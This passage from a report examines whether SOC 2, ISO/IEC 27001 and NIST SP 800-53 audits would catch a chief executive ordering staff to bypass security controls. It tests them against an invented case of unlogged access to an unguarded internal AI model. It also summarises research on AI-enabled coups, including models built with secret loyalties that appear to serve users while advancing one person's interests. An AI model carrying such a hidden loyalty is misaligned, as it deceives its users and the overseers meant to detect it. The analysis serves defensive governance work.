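# Do security audits and certifications treat company leadership as a threat?

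## What a security audit is, and what it would mean to treat leaders as a threat

A security audit is a review in which an assessor checks whether an organisation protects its computer systems and data in the way it claims to. Customers, business partners and regulators rely on these reviews because they cannot check for themselves. For example, a hospital that keeps patient records with a cloud provider cannot inspect the provider's data centre or access logs, so it reads an audit report. The best-known frameworks are SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and SP 800-53. In SOC 2, an accountant examines a system that management has described. Under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard, top management sets the scope and accepts the risk. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which federal agencies apply in a process where one senior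 official accepts the risk.

Leaders are a less familiar threat to such systems than hackers, thieves or disgruntled engineers, but a leader could order staff to set a security measure aside. "Leadership" here means the chief executive, other senior executives and controlling founders. It does not include the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive in most companies. Because management usually commissions the review, it is unclear whether the review would catch such an order or was designed to.

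### How a review works

A control is a measure that reduces a security risk, such as a log of who opened which file or a rule that a second engineer must approve a change. An audit begins when management writes down which systems it covers and which controls protect them. The auditor then gathers evidence (settings, logs, approval tickets, interviews with staff), compares it with criteria, meaning a published list of what good controls should achieve, and reports the results.

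The reference table *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) sets out who does what in a SOC 2 examination. Management, the "responsible party", provides a description of the system and asserts in writing that the description matches the system, that the controls were suitably designed, and that they worked throughout the period under review. The auditor gives an opinion on those same points and describes the tests and their results. The auditor is therefore checking a claim, which is a narrower job than searching for whatever might be wrong. Only people who know the system well enough to interpret the report may use it, such as customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators.

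A control can be well designed and still fail in use. Suppose a company requires two engineers to approve every grant of access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. An assessor can judge the rule's design by reading it and deciding whether it is sensible. To judge its operating effectiveness, the assessor has to check that each grant from, say, the past six months has two approvals. A "type 2" SOC report covers both design and operating effectiveness over a period, whereas a "type 1" report covers only design, as of a single date.

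If the assessor draws the sample from the approval tickets, it cannot include access that was granted without a ticket. A careful assessor instead takes the list of accounts from the system itself and looks for any without a ticket. This works when an administrator forgot to file the ticket, but less well when the administrator was instructed to leave no trace.

### An opinion, a certificate and a permission

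Different frameworks produce different kinds of results. SOC 2 is a type of attestation, in which an accountant gives an opinion on whether management's statement about its controls is fair. According to *Providing flexibility to CPAs*, an article from the Minnesota accountants' society (MNCPA), the responsible party evaluates the matter against criteria and provides a written assertion before the accountant gives an opinion. The accountant must be independent of the responsible party and of whoever ordered the work, if that is someone else.

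*Conformity assessment*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, but separate certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates. An accreditation body in turn vouches for the certifiers, as ISO explains elsewhere. A SOC 2 examination produces a report and no certificate, according to arc42's *SOC 2*, a reference page for software architects, though people often confuse these examinations with certification.

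NIST's glossary entry *security authorization to operate* describes government authorization as a management decision by one or more senior federal officials to let a system run and explicitly accept the risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation. Outside assessors may inform that decision, but an official inside the government makes it. This matters a good deal when leaders themselves may be the threat, because authorization rests on a senior person's judgement, whereas an attestation at least adds someone else's opinion to management's statement.

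### Privileged users, and the people who give them orders

Administrators receive close attention in security rules. Privileged access is the right to change systems, permissions or logs rather than merely use them. The same NIST glossary defines a *privileged user* as someone "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users may not. Under this definition, authorization is enough to make a user trusted.

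The usual remedy is to have few such users and to monitor them. The NIST text in CSF Tools' *Least Privilege — Privileged Accounts*, a third-party copy, recommends restricting these accounts to specific people or roles. CSF Tools' *Least Privilege — Privileged Functions* contains a companion requirement that organisations log every use of a privileged function, such as setting up accounts or changing a system's configuration. An administrator who creates a secret account should therefore leave a record, although somebody with the same rights could turn off the log.

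Many organisations also keep break-glass access, which lets an engineer skip normal approval in an emergency, on the understanding that somebody will review the session afterwards.

Whether these measures are enough depends on the threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. Measures that stop a stranger on the internet may be useless against an administrator, and those that stop an administrator acting alone may be useless against one acting on orders. A chief executive may well have no privileged access, but has authority over the people who do, and can promote them, dismiss them, or tell them that the lawyers have already approved the request.

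Financial auditors use the term "management override" for a manager's use of authority to set aside a control that otherwise works. The security version is an executive-ordered bypass, in which leadership instructs staff to disable, skip or grant an exception to a security control. Here too, the control need not be faulty.

### Why the question arises for frontier AI

At most companies, an executive who bypasses the access rules can read confidential material or steal. Some researchers think the stakes are much higher at companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest argument for this view.

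Its starting point is that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed other people. Soldiers, civil servants and ordinary workers can refuse, stall or talk to the press. AI systems that could do all of these people's work would remove the need for their cooperation, and whom the systems obey would then matter a great deal.

Two of the dangers in the paper concern company executives directly. One is exclusive access. As models become more dangerous, companies will restrict who may use them, but Forethought doubts that the restrictions will bind a chief executive. He could demand unmonitored use, arguing that it makes him more productive or reduces legal liability. Employees would find this hard to prevent, and once AI systems do the research themselves, there may be fewer employees to notice it.

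The other danger is a secret loyalty, where a model appears to serve its users while advancing one person's interests. An executive could order AI systems to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later generations, until models with the same secret loyalty were running inside governments and armed forces.

From this the paper derives a demand that bears directly on security audits. Information security at AI companies should be "robust against senior executives". The measures it proposes are mostly familiar ones:

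- a requirement that several people approve access to models without safeguards, or an interface that logs all use of them
- separate teams for separate stages of development, and more than one reviewer for all code that goes into a model
- a digital fingerprint of each finished model, kept in several safe places, so that people can check whether anybody has altered it
- a team of testers who try, in realistic conditions, to get at an unguarded model or to plant a secret loyalty.

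The paper also calls for "alignment audits", which look for hidden objectives in the model itself. A security audit instead examines who could have accessed or changed the model and whether anyone would know.

The paper reasons from incentives and invented scenarios, and it says the dangers depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. The main technical uncertainty is whether a secret loyalty could escape detection. Detection methods will improve too, and the paper does not claim that secret loyalties will necessarily stay hidden. Its greater concern is that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to the model and its training data.

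Davidson was franker about this in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of AXRP, a podcast that interviews AI researchers. He pointed out that a company would have to hide the loyalty from its own staff and from every future test. If somebody had stored the weights, a new method could expose the scheme five years later. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, by either a company or a head of state, at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". It is too rough to rely on. His working gave two doubtful steps a 40% chance each, which comes to 16%, and he wondered as he talked whether the figure should be higher.

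The concern about exclusive access is better supported, because it needs no undiscovered technique. Davidson expects AI companies to have such access over the rest of society by default, and he sees few effective checks on their chief executives. Forethought notes that companies already keep "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails, for employees to use. A forum post, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, applies the same worry to Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Through a programme called Glasswing, Anthropic strengthened the defences of critical organisations before deploying a model with much better hacking abilities. The post calls this a useful precedent but objects that it lets a few private actors decide who may prepare. The objection is to concentrated control, so it would apply even if everyone at Anthropic behaved impeccably.

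The paper concedes an awkward objection to the whole programme, which is that a leader powerful enough to be dangerous may also be powerful enough to remove the safeguards. It replies that a leader could not remove some safeguards alone, such as government oversight, that cheap and well-justified measures are harder to argue away, and that many people would seize power only if the opportunity came easily. This reply seems fair, but it relies on somebody noticing when a safeguard disappears, which is the purpose of an audit.

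### One order, and five questions about it

The rest of this report uses an invented case as a test. The chief executive of an AI company tells an administrator to give him access to a version of an internal model that does not refuse dangerous requests, and to keep his sessions out of the logs. His reason may be a confidential deal that he does not want engineers to read about. The administrator is authorized to create accounts and change logging settings, and does as he asks. Nobody steals a password or breaks into anything.

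An assessor who arrives months later may find a ticket for the account with the chief executive's own approval on it, a break-glass session that nobody reviewed, or nothing. The ticket is in some ways the most troubling, because a test that checks only whether a sufficiently senior person approved the access would count the chief executive's order as proof that the control works. Dual authorization, which requires two people to approve an action, helps only if the second person can safely refuse. Forethought calls for multi-party permissions, but their effectiveness depends largely on whether all the parties report to the same person.

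The chief executive in this example may only want to use a good model for an afternoon. An assessor cannot know his intentions and does not need to. Treating leadership as a threat means planning in advance for such an order, whoever gives it. A bank can similarly require two signatures on a large payment without suspecting its manager of theft. Five questions determine whether a given kind of review treats leadership as a threat in this sense.

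1. Does the threat statement include leadership? Many documents speak of "insiders", a word that covers a chief executive in principle. An assessor who reads it may still think only of engineers.

2. Who sets the scope? Scope means the systems, people, period and criteria that a review covers. If management can leave out the computers on which internal models run, the account in the example never comes up.

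3. Does any procedure test an executive-ordered bypass? An assessor could stage such an order and see what the administrator does, or search the live system for access that nobody outside leadership approved. This question probably carries the most weight. A review that never mentions executives might still stumble on the account if its tests are good, while a review that names them and tests nothing will not.

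4. Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the assessor? An accountant can meet the formal rules on independence and still hope that the client will come back next year.

5. Who receives the findings, and can they act against leadership? A customer can cancel a contract, if the report tells it enough to want to. A board can dismiss a chief executive, unless he is also a founder with the votes to replace the board. If the finding goes only to the chief executive, he learns that his account is visible and very little else happens.

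## SOC 2: management describes the system that the auditor examines

In a SOC 2 examination, which follows rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), management makes several decisions before the auditor tests anything. These decisions largely determine whether the chief executive's order could be discovered. Outsiders seldom see a complete SOC 2 report because only certain readers may use one, but METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) is public and shows how management and the auditor divide the work. METR is a non-profit with about 30 staff that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it holds confidential information about models that AI companies have not yet released. It is far smaller than those companies, and nothing in its report suggests misconduct.

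### From the choice of criteria to the opinion

Management first chooses which services the examination will cover. *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report*, by the accounting firm Crowe, advises companies that they need not include every service they offer and should weigh the costs and benefits of adding one. Management also chooses among five categories of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. An examination of security alone, which METR chose, needs only the "common criteria" that apply to all five categories.

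Management then writes the system description. METR's description covers the platform where it tests AI models, including the stored results and the tools for changing the software. It leaves out "developer sandboxes and non-production accounts", meaning the places where engineers experiment and the accounts separate from the live service. When a supplier runs part of a system, management may describe the supplier's controls or leave them out, according to the Department of Labor table comparing SOC examinations. METR left out the controls of Amazon Web Services, which hosts its platform, and the auditor did not evaluate them.

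The auditor checks the description against published criteria, so management cannot leave out an awkward part of a system while claiming to describe all of it. But if management openly limits the description to one product, the auditor examines only that product.

Management also selects the controls. The criteria specify results, such as the company authorizing new users before giving them access, and management lists the measures it uses to achieve them. Management then signs its assertion, which METR's management gave "to the best of our knowledge and belief".

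At the front of its report on METR, the auditor, Insight Assurance, says METR is responsible for selecting the criteria, stating the controls and "identifying the risks that threaten the achievement of the service organization's service commitments". The auditor is responsible for giving an opinion. At a company like the one in the example, then, everyone who would have to list "our chief executive may order staff to bypass the controls" as a risk works for the chief executive.

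The auditor next gathers evidence and asks for a representation letter, in which management confirms in writing what it has told the auditor. Weaver's *AICPA Issues Clarified Attestation Standard*, a summary from another accounting firm, explains that accountants must request both an assertion and such a letter in every attestation engagement. The chief executive in the example might sign the letter himself, or a colleague who knows nothing of the order might sign it in good faith. A signature makes a lie riskier for the liar, but the auditor still has to discover the lie by other means.

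Finally, the auditor gives an opinion. Insight Assurance found METR's description of its system and the design of its controls satisfactory "in all material respects", which allows for minor faults.

### What a Type 1 report cannot show

METR's report is a Type 1, so it covers only the design of the controls as of 1 August 2025. The auditor, who signed it on 16 December, concluded that METR's controls would give reasonable assurance "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". The auditor gave no opinion on whether they did, and a Type 1 report doesn't list tests and results. For example, METR lists a quarterly review of who has access to its systems. The report shows that the auditor considers this a suitable control, but not whether anyone at METR has ever carried out such a review.

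A Type 1 report therefore could not reveal the order in the example, even if the chief executive gave it on the date of the examination. It could only reveal a bypass that the company had written into its rules, such as a policy that exempts executives from logging. Only a Type 2 examination has a real chance of finding the account.

The auditor acknowledges part of this problem in a paragraph headed "Inherent Limitations". The auditor warns that any system of control is subject to "the possibility of human error and the circumvention of controls", and that controls may become inadequate if conditions change. The paragraph does not distinguish between an engineer who gets around a control and a chief executive who orders the engineer to do it.

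### The criteria that touch on leadership

AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) sets out criteria, which are results that a company must achieve if they apply to its system. Each criterion has several "points of focus", which describe what good controls might cover. Management may adapt these points or substitute its own, and using the criteria "does not require an assessment of whether each point of focus is addressed". Much of the text about how leaders behave is in these optional points.

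| Criterion | What the company must show | Optional point of focus closest to leadership | Controls that METR lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC1.1 | A commitment to integrity and ethical values | Directors and managers set the tone through their own behaviour | Background checks, a code of conduct, confidentiality agreements, yearly staff evaluations |
| CC1.2 | A board that is independent of management and oversees internal control | Directors can ask senior management probing questions | A yearly briefing from senior management, expertise on the board, some independent directors |
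| CC3.3 | Attention to possible fraud when it assesses risks | How management and other staff might commit or justify wrongdoing | A yearly risk assessment that considers fraud |
| CC6.1 to CC6.3 | Control over who has access, with regard to least privilege and segregation of duties | The owner of the data or system authorizes access | Access by job role, quarterly access reviews |
| CC7.1 and CC7.2 | Monitoring for risky configuration changes and for anomalies | Detection of "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel" | Log management, intrusion detection, automatic alerts |
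| CC8.1 | Authorization, testing and approval of changes | A process for emergency changes | Review and approval before a change goes live |

The access criteria, which seem the most relevant to the order, depend on who may authorize access. If company policy treats the chief executive as the owner of the model, his approval is the authorization that the point of focus recommends. Segregation of duties, the principle that nobody should control every step of a sensitive task, gives an auditor better grounds to object, since the chief executive both requested and approved the access. However, CC6.3 requires only that the company give "consideration" to the principle.

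The phrase "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel" comes closest to describing what the administrator does. A monitoring tool might well raise an alert when an administrator excludes someone's sessions from the logs. At METR, "Upper management evaluates the facts and circumstances related to any suspected control breakdown." That arrangement is sensible when an engineer has been careless, but it fails if upper management ordered the exclusion.

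METR's rules on changes would probably do more. Someone other than the person who makes a change must approve it, and the version-control log permanently records each change. An administrator who altered the logging settings through this process would need a colleague's approval and would leave a trace. He might avoid both if he could alter the settings by hand on the live system, so an auditor should ask who has the rights to do that.

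Nearly all the access and monitoring criteria only require controls that "meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, these objectives are the company's commitments to customers and its requirements for the system, including relevant laws. An AI company may have promised customers to keep their data confidential but promised nothing about who inside the company may use a model that does not refuse dangerous requests. The chief executive could then have unlogged sessions with such a model without breaking any commitment that the auditor checks.

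### Whether the rules name management override

The common criteria in the AICPA's 2020 text and their points of focus do not mention management override by name. Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, explains that the AICPA's 2022 revision changed and added points of focus but left the criteria as they were. An article by the audit firm Linford & Co quotes the AICPA's guide for SOC 2 auditors, which lists five points of focus for CC3.3, the fraud criterion, and none of them mentions override. The firm itself recommends that companies consider "potential insider threats and management override of controls". A careful auditor may well raise the subject, but the criteria do not require a company to list override among its risks.

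The guide's definition of fraud also fits poorly when an executive bypasses a control openly. Coalfire's *Successful SOC 2 Approaches to Address Fraud Risk* quotes the definition as "an intentional act involving the use of deception that results in a misstatement". A chief executive who openly tells an administrator to skip the logging has not deceived anyone. The deception begins when management assures the auditor that the logs cover everybody. Before that, the auditor would more naturally treat the bypass as a deficiency, meaning a control that did not work.

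The contents list on the bookseller World of Books' site shows that the guide has a section on how auditors should respond to suspected fraud, breaches of law, misstatements and deficiencies. The section's heading does not mention override, though an override could fall under fraud or deficiencies. For examinations in general, CPA Academy, an accounting training provider, says the accountant should report known or suspected fraud, along with any relevant control deficiencies, to the responsible party. In a SOC 2 examination that party is management, so in the example the auditor would first report the discovery to the people who gave the order, although another criterion, CC4.2, requires the company to tell the board about deficiencies "as appropriate". By contrast, auditors of financial statements have an explicit duty to test for management override.

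These duties could change. A comment letter from the accounting firm RSM (2026) refers to a draft revision of the examination standard, dated 26 February 2026.

### The order in a Type 2 examination

Suppose first that the internal model runs on a system covered by management's description, and that the company created 200 accounts there during the period. The auditor picks 25 at random from the system's own list and checks that they were properly approved. (The numbers are invented.) The chief executive's account has a one-in-eight chance of being in the sample. An auditor who tests every account with access to unguarded models would certainly check it, so whether it gets checked depends largely on whether the auditor thinks these accounts deserve special attention.

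Even if the account is in the sample, the result depends on the company's rule. If the rule requires approval by any senior manager, the ticket with the chief executive's name on it passes. If the rule requires two approvers, or one who is not the requester, the auditor records an exception, a case where the control did not work as management described it. An account with no ticket is an exception under either rule.

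The exception would appear among the test results, probably as "one of 25 accounts lacked the required approval", without naming the account holder. The auditor would then judge whether one failure matters enough to change the opinion, and it may not. If the opinion doesn't change, a customer would have to read the rest of the report to find the exception and ask about it.

If a company requires someone to review every emergency ("break-glass") session, and management reports that there were none, the auditor has no reviews to test. Schellman, another audit firm, explains that the updated AICPA guide covers controls that did not operate during the period, including how the auditor should present them and what they might mean for the opinion. That works well for a company that had no emergencies, but its records would look the same as those of a company where an administrator had kept the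 chief executive's session out of the logs.

If the model instead runs on a research cluster that management left out of the description, as METR left out its developer sandboxes, the order would never come up in the audit. This is more likely for an AI company that seeks a SOC 2 report on the product it sells, because the models that Forethought worries about most are internal ones, which customers do not use. The auditor could give an honest and favourable opinion on the product while the chief executive used the internal model without any record.

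All of this assumes that the auditor adapts the work to the client. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) warns that some auditors may instead produce identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across engagements, particularly at firms that rely heavily on compliance software. It states that such work breaches professional standards. The AICPA has told peer reviewers, accountants who inspect other firms' work, that one file often doesn't reveal the problem. If they see worrying signs, they may compare about five engagements led by different partners. The article gives no figure for how common the practice is. An auditor who uses the same risk assessment for every client is unlikely to ask what happens when a founder with a majority of the votes wants his sessions kept out of the logs.

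### Board oversight and the tone at the top

Accountants could fairly reply that SOC 2 does examine leadership. CC1.1 covers integrity, with "tone at the top" as its first point of focus, and CC1.2 requires a board independent of management. The AICPA also presents the work as rigorous. *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, in its Journal of Accountancy, puts SOC 2 at the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements.

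The comparison is correct, but a level of assurance describes only how confident the auditor must be in the opinion. The opinion still does not cover systems that management left out of its description.

The point about the board is stronger, because CC1.2 is a criterion and an independent board can dismiss a chief executive. An auditor could ask the directors whether they have ever reviewed the chief executive's access. But METR's controls show how a company can satisfy the criterion with much less, by having senior management brief the board on security risk at least once a year. If the chief executive controls the briefing, the directors will not hear about his order. METR's controls for CC1.1 have a similar weakness for this purpose, because they consist of checks on new employees, agreements for employees and contractors to sign, and managers' evaluations of the people below them.

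Small companies may not need an independent board. *Board of Directors* (Anderson, 2022) notes that the AICPA's definition of a board includes the owner of a small business. Drata's *Are we required to have an independent Board of Directors* quotes 2020 AICPA guidance that an owner who supervises the work closely can make up for a lack of segregated duties. This makes sense for mistakes by staff, but close supervision makes the risk worse when the threat is an order from the owner. The guidance does recognize that missing oversight can increase the risk of fraud, and that an auditor may modify the opinion on design when the owner is not competent to provide oversight. A frontier AI company is too large and complex to rely on this allowance for small companies, so it would need a board, and the auditor would need to decide how much evidence of independence is enough.

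The administrator in the example may need help before any auditor arrives. The AICPA suggests a whistle-blower hotline under CC2.2, the criterion on internal communication, for cases when "normal channels are inoperative or ineffective". A hotline would suit the administrator if the normal channel leads to the chief executive. But the hotline is a point of focus, so a company can leave it out. METR lists seven controls for CC2.2, and none is a hotline, though it may have one it did not list.

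## ISO/IEC 27001: top management sets the scope and accepts the risk

A SOC 2 auditor examines what management has stated about a system's controls. An ISO/IEC 27001 certifier instead examines an information security management system, the processes a company uses to find its security risks, decide what to do about them and check that it has done so. According to the introduction to the current edition (ISO, 2022), readers can use the standard to assess whether an organisation meets its "own information security requirements", so two certified companies can have very different levels of security. Executives also have a larger formal role than in SOC 2, because top management has to lead the system and people called risk owners accept whatever risk remains.

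### One risk, from scope to management review

Suppose the AI company in the example wants to manage the risk that someone uses an unguarded internal model without leaving a record. It first sets the scope, under clause 4.3. It must consider its own circumstances, the requirements of "interested parties" such as customers and regulators, and its links to other organisations' work, and it must document the scope. The company decides which of the interested parties' requirements to address and, as in SOC 2, can leave the research cluster that runs the internal model out of the scope.

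A narrow scope can also change who counts as top management. ISO/IEC 27000, the standard's companion vocabulary, defines the term as the people who direct an organisation at the highest level. If the scope covers only part of the organisation, top management means the people who direct that part. The head of a product division could then perform all of top management's duties, and the certifier would have little reason to speak to the chief executive.

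If the company does include the cluster in the scope, clauses 5.1 to 5.3 require top management to set a security policy, provide resources, promote improvement and assign responsibilities. Someone must also report to top management on how well the system performs. These clauses address the common problem of leaders taking too little interest in security, but not the problem of a leader who wants to bypass it.

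The company then assesses its risks under clause 6.1.2. It decides what level of risk it will accept, identifies its risks, names an owner for each, and estimates the consequences and the "realistic likelihood". A risk owner must be accountable for the risk and have the authority to manage it, so a senior executive may well own the risks to a company's most valuable model.

The assessment covers losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Stealing the model's weights clearly causes a loss of confidentiality, but a chief executive who uses the model for something dangerous may cause none of these losses, since he is allowed to see it and leaves it unchanged. The missing log fits the clause better, because a log with gaps has lost some of its integrity.

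Under clause 6.1.3, the company chooses how to treat its risks and which controls it needs, then compares those controls with Annex A of the standard to make sure it hasn't missed any. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls, the reasons for them, whether the company has implemented them, and why it has excluded any Annex A controls. The risk owners then approve the treatment plan and accept the "residual" risk, which the controls do not remove.

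Clause 9.2 requires impartial internal audits, with results reported to "relevant management", though how impartial the auditors can be about the chief executive depends on whom they work for. Clause 9.3 requires top management to review the whole system, including audit results, failures and the state of the risk treatment plan. Under the standard, an internal auditor's discovery of the chief executive's account would therefore be reported to the chief executive.

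### The controls that could bind a leader

Annex A has 93 controls, down from 114 in the 2013 edition, according to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*. A company that claims conformity may not exclude anything in clauses 4 to 10, but it may exclude an Annex A control if it justifies the exclusion in the Statement of Applicability.

Most of the controls are one sentence long. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, gives detailed advice on each, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 27002 : 2022* (2022) reproduces its text unchanged. But certifiers assess companies against ISO/IEC 27001, so a company can depart from the advice in ISO/IEC 27002 and still keep its certificate.

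| Control | What Annex A requires | Advice in ISO/IEC 27002 closest to the order | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 Segregation of duties | Separation of conflicting duties | Different people request, approve and implement access | Which duties conflict |
| 5.4 Management responsibilities | Management makes all personnel follow the security rules | A confidential channel for reporting violations | The rules, and whether a channel is practicable |
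| 5.35 Independent review | Reviews at planned intervals or after significant changes | Reviewers outside the line of authority | When to hold a review and whom to appoint |
| 8.2 Privileged access rights | Restriction and management of these rights | A record of every privilege, and logs of all privileged access | Who can approve access |
| 8.15 Logging | Production, storage, protection and analysis of logs | No user can delete or switch off logs of their own activities | What to log, and for what purpose |
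| 8.18 Privileged utility programs | Tight control of programs that can override other controls | Authorization for one-off use, and logs of all use | Who may use the programs |

A frontier AI company is unlikely to exclude these controls entirely, because it could hardly persuade a certifier that it needs no logs. Tailoring them is easier. Top management approves the general security policy, while managers at an "appropriate level" approve the detailed policies on subjects such as access and logging. An executive who wants an exemption can ask for one in the detailed policies.

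ISO/IEC 27002 does treat leaders as bound by the rules. Its definition of "personnel" includes the governing body and top management, so control 5.4 in principle requires management to make the chief executive follow the security policy. It is hard to see who in management would enforce this against the chief executive.

Segregation of duties is the most promising of the six. One of its stated purposes is to reduce the risk of "bypassing of information security controls", and Annex A requires companies to separate conflicting duties, which is firmer than the "consideration" in SOC 2. If the company has listed requesting and approving access as conflicting, the chief executive breaks the rule by doing both. Under the advice, companies should also consider collusion, which means two people agreeing to cheat, but an administrator who follows an order may not think he is cheating.

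The logging advice is written for an administrator who wants to hide his own activity, so it doesn't quite cover this example, where the administrator turns off the logging of someone else's. Other parts of the Bureau of Indian Standards' guidance would help more. It recommends recording any change to system settings, and mentions logs that allow new entries but no alterations. With such a log, the company would at least have a record of when the chief executive's sessions stopped appearing.

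Control 6.8 requires a mechanism for staff to report suspected security events, which they could use to report the administrator himself. This is stronger than SOC 2, which makes a hotline optional, but ISO only advises confidentiality for the person who reports.

No clause or control requires anyone to test whether an administrator would refuse an improper order. Control 8.34 requires testers and "appropriate management" to agree on any test of live systems. An assessor who wanted to stage such an order would therefore need the consent of a manager who could keep the test secret from the chief executive.

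### The certification audit

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 27006-1, which adds requirements for information security. ISO revised ISO/IEC 27006-1 in March 2024 (ISO, 2024). In stage 1 of the initial audit, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and examine records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. Surveillance audits follow at least once a year, and the company must renew the certificate every three years.

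Auditors can challenge the documents a company gives them. *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*, an article from the Chartered Quality Institute, explains that auditors consider the boundary of the system, the risk assessment, and how the risk decision relates to the treatment plan and the Statement of Applicability. An auditor can therefore question a boundary that makes no sense, or ask why the company omitted a control that its own risk assessment calls for. But auditors work from samples, as in SOC 2, and in large organisations they may visit only some of the sites. A company may also consider the logs of its most advanced models too confidential to show to an outsider, and the certifier must then decide whether it can audit the system without them.

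When a company fails to meet a requirement of the standard or of its own rules, the auditor records a nonconformity. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and the company must correct it before it receives a certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is usually enough. After certification, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, or narrow its scope to exclude the failing part. If that part is the research cluster, the company would keep a valid certificate for its product and have no outside review of the cluster.

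The impartiality rules mostly concern the certifier's own interests. A certifier may not advise clients on their management systems, and IAS (2021), an accreditation body, warns in slides on ISO/IEC 17021-1 that carrying out internal audits for a client it certifies is a significant threat to the certifier's impartiality. European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* explains that if a related company gave the advice, the recognized remedy is to wait at least two years before certifying the client. European Accreditation also bars salespeople from taking part in certifying clients they introduced if their pay depends on a positive result. The Italian accreditation body ACCREDIA (2020) considers clients who pay the certifier a potential threat to impartiality, and increases its surveillance of certifiers that depend on a single client. These rules make it harder for a certifier to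 approve its own work or sell a result, but they don't address risks that the client's chief executive accepted before the certifier arrived.

### The same order, with and without a signature

Suppose the research cluster is in scope, the chief executive is the risk owner for the internal model, and he signs a risk acceptance before his first session. The document describes the risk that nobody could later reconstruct what he did, rates it as low because he is the only user, gives the confidential deal as the reason for accepting it, and sets a review date. The company amends its logging policy to exempt his sessions. It could use the same form for an everyday exception, such as letting an executive use his own phone. High Table, a company that sells certification templates, advises readers of its guide *ISO 27001:2022 Clause 8.3 Information Security Risk Treatment Explained* to get leadership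 to sign off every accepted risk and to keep the paperwork as audit evidence.

The auditor finds that the company assessed the risk, named an owner, compared the rating with its own criteria and obtained the owner's acceptance, as clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.3 require. Control 8.15 may not help the auditor object, because the company still produces logs and has decided in writing what they should contain. Even an auditor who dislikes the arrangement might have no requirement on which to base a nonconformity.

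A determined auditor could find grounds to object to the chief executive's exemption from logging. The company's criteria might rule out unlogged use, a contract or law might require complete logs, or the list of conflicting duties might bar the chief executive from approving his own request. The auditor could also dispute the low rating, or argue that exempting the most powerful user defeats the purpose of logging. But most of these objections rely on a rule the company chose to adopt, and the others require the auditor to overrule an executive's judgement about his own business.

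If the chief executive phones the administrator and nobody writes anything down, the result is clearly a nonconformity on several counts. The administrator granted access outside the authorization process, changed a security setting without approval and left out logs that the company's policy requires, and there is no record that anyone accepted the risk. The auditor might call this minor for a single account but, as in SOC 2, would have difficulty finding it.

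The order with a full record may well pass an audit, and the unrecorded order, which would fail, leaves an auditor little to find. Correcting the failure could even make the same order acceptable in future. Clause 10.2 requires the company to look for the cause of a nonconformity and consider how to remove it. If the company decides that the cause was missing paperwork, the chief executive can sign a risk acceptance next time.

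### Why executives accept the risk

This design makes sense because no company can eliminate every risk, and somebody has to decide when more protection would cost more than it is worth. The Bureau of Indian Standards recommends balancing the resources a company spends on controls against the damage incidents would do to the business. An engineer usually lacks the authority to delay a product and the budget to rebuild a logging system. An outside auditor knows less about the business and doesn't have to live with the decision. Naming an owner also prevents the common situation where everyone knows about a weakness but nobody is responsible for it.

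All of this assumes that the risk owner wants the risk to be small. An owner who creates the risk both benefits from the bypass and decides whether the risk is tolerable. The design also works badly when the harm would fall on outsiders. ISO/IEC 27002 defines a threat as something that can harm "a system or organization", but the coups that Forethought describes would mainly harm people outside the company. Requirements from regulators and customers can bring in wider interests, but only if the company agrees to address those requirements or the law compels it to.

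A company could fix much of this within the standard. It could make a board committee the owner of any risk that leadership creates, or forbid people to accept risks that arise from their own conduct. If the chief executive then signed off on such a risk, that would be a nonconformity, and a certifier could cite the written rule. ISO/IEC 27001 permits such a rule but does not require it, and management could drop it before the next audit.

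### Whether ISO/IEC 42001 changes the answer

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same kind of management system to AI. It requires a broader assessment, in which a company considers what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and society as well as to itself. Its list of controls includes event logs and a process for reporting concerns. Authority is divided in much the same way: the company sets the scope, top management leads and reviews the system, and managers chosen by the company accept the remaining risk. The chief executive could probably still approve his own unlogged sessions, although the company would first have to assess how the model might affect outsiders.

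## NIST SP 800-53: one senior official accepts the risk

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls almost 500 pages long. It describes them in far more detail than ISO/IEC 27001, which gives each control one sentence. Several of the controls in SP 800-53 could stop the administrator in the example from carrying out the order alone. US federal agencies must apply a minimum set from the catalogue, while companies can choose whether to use it. Nobody applies every control, so it matters who selects them and who can drop them. In NIST's process, one senior official approves the selection and later accepts whatever risk remains.

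### From the catalogue to a signature

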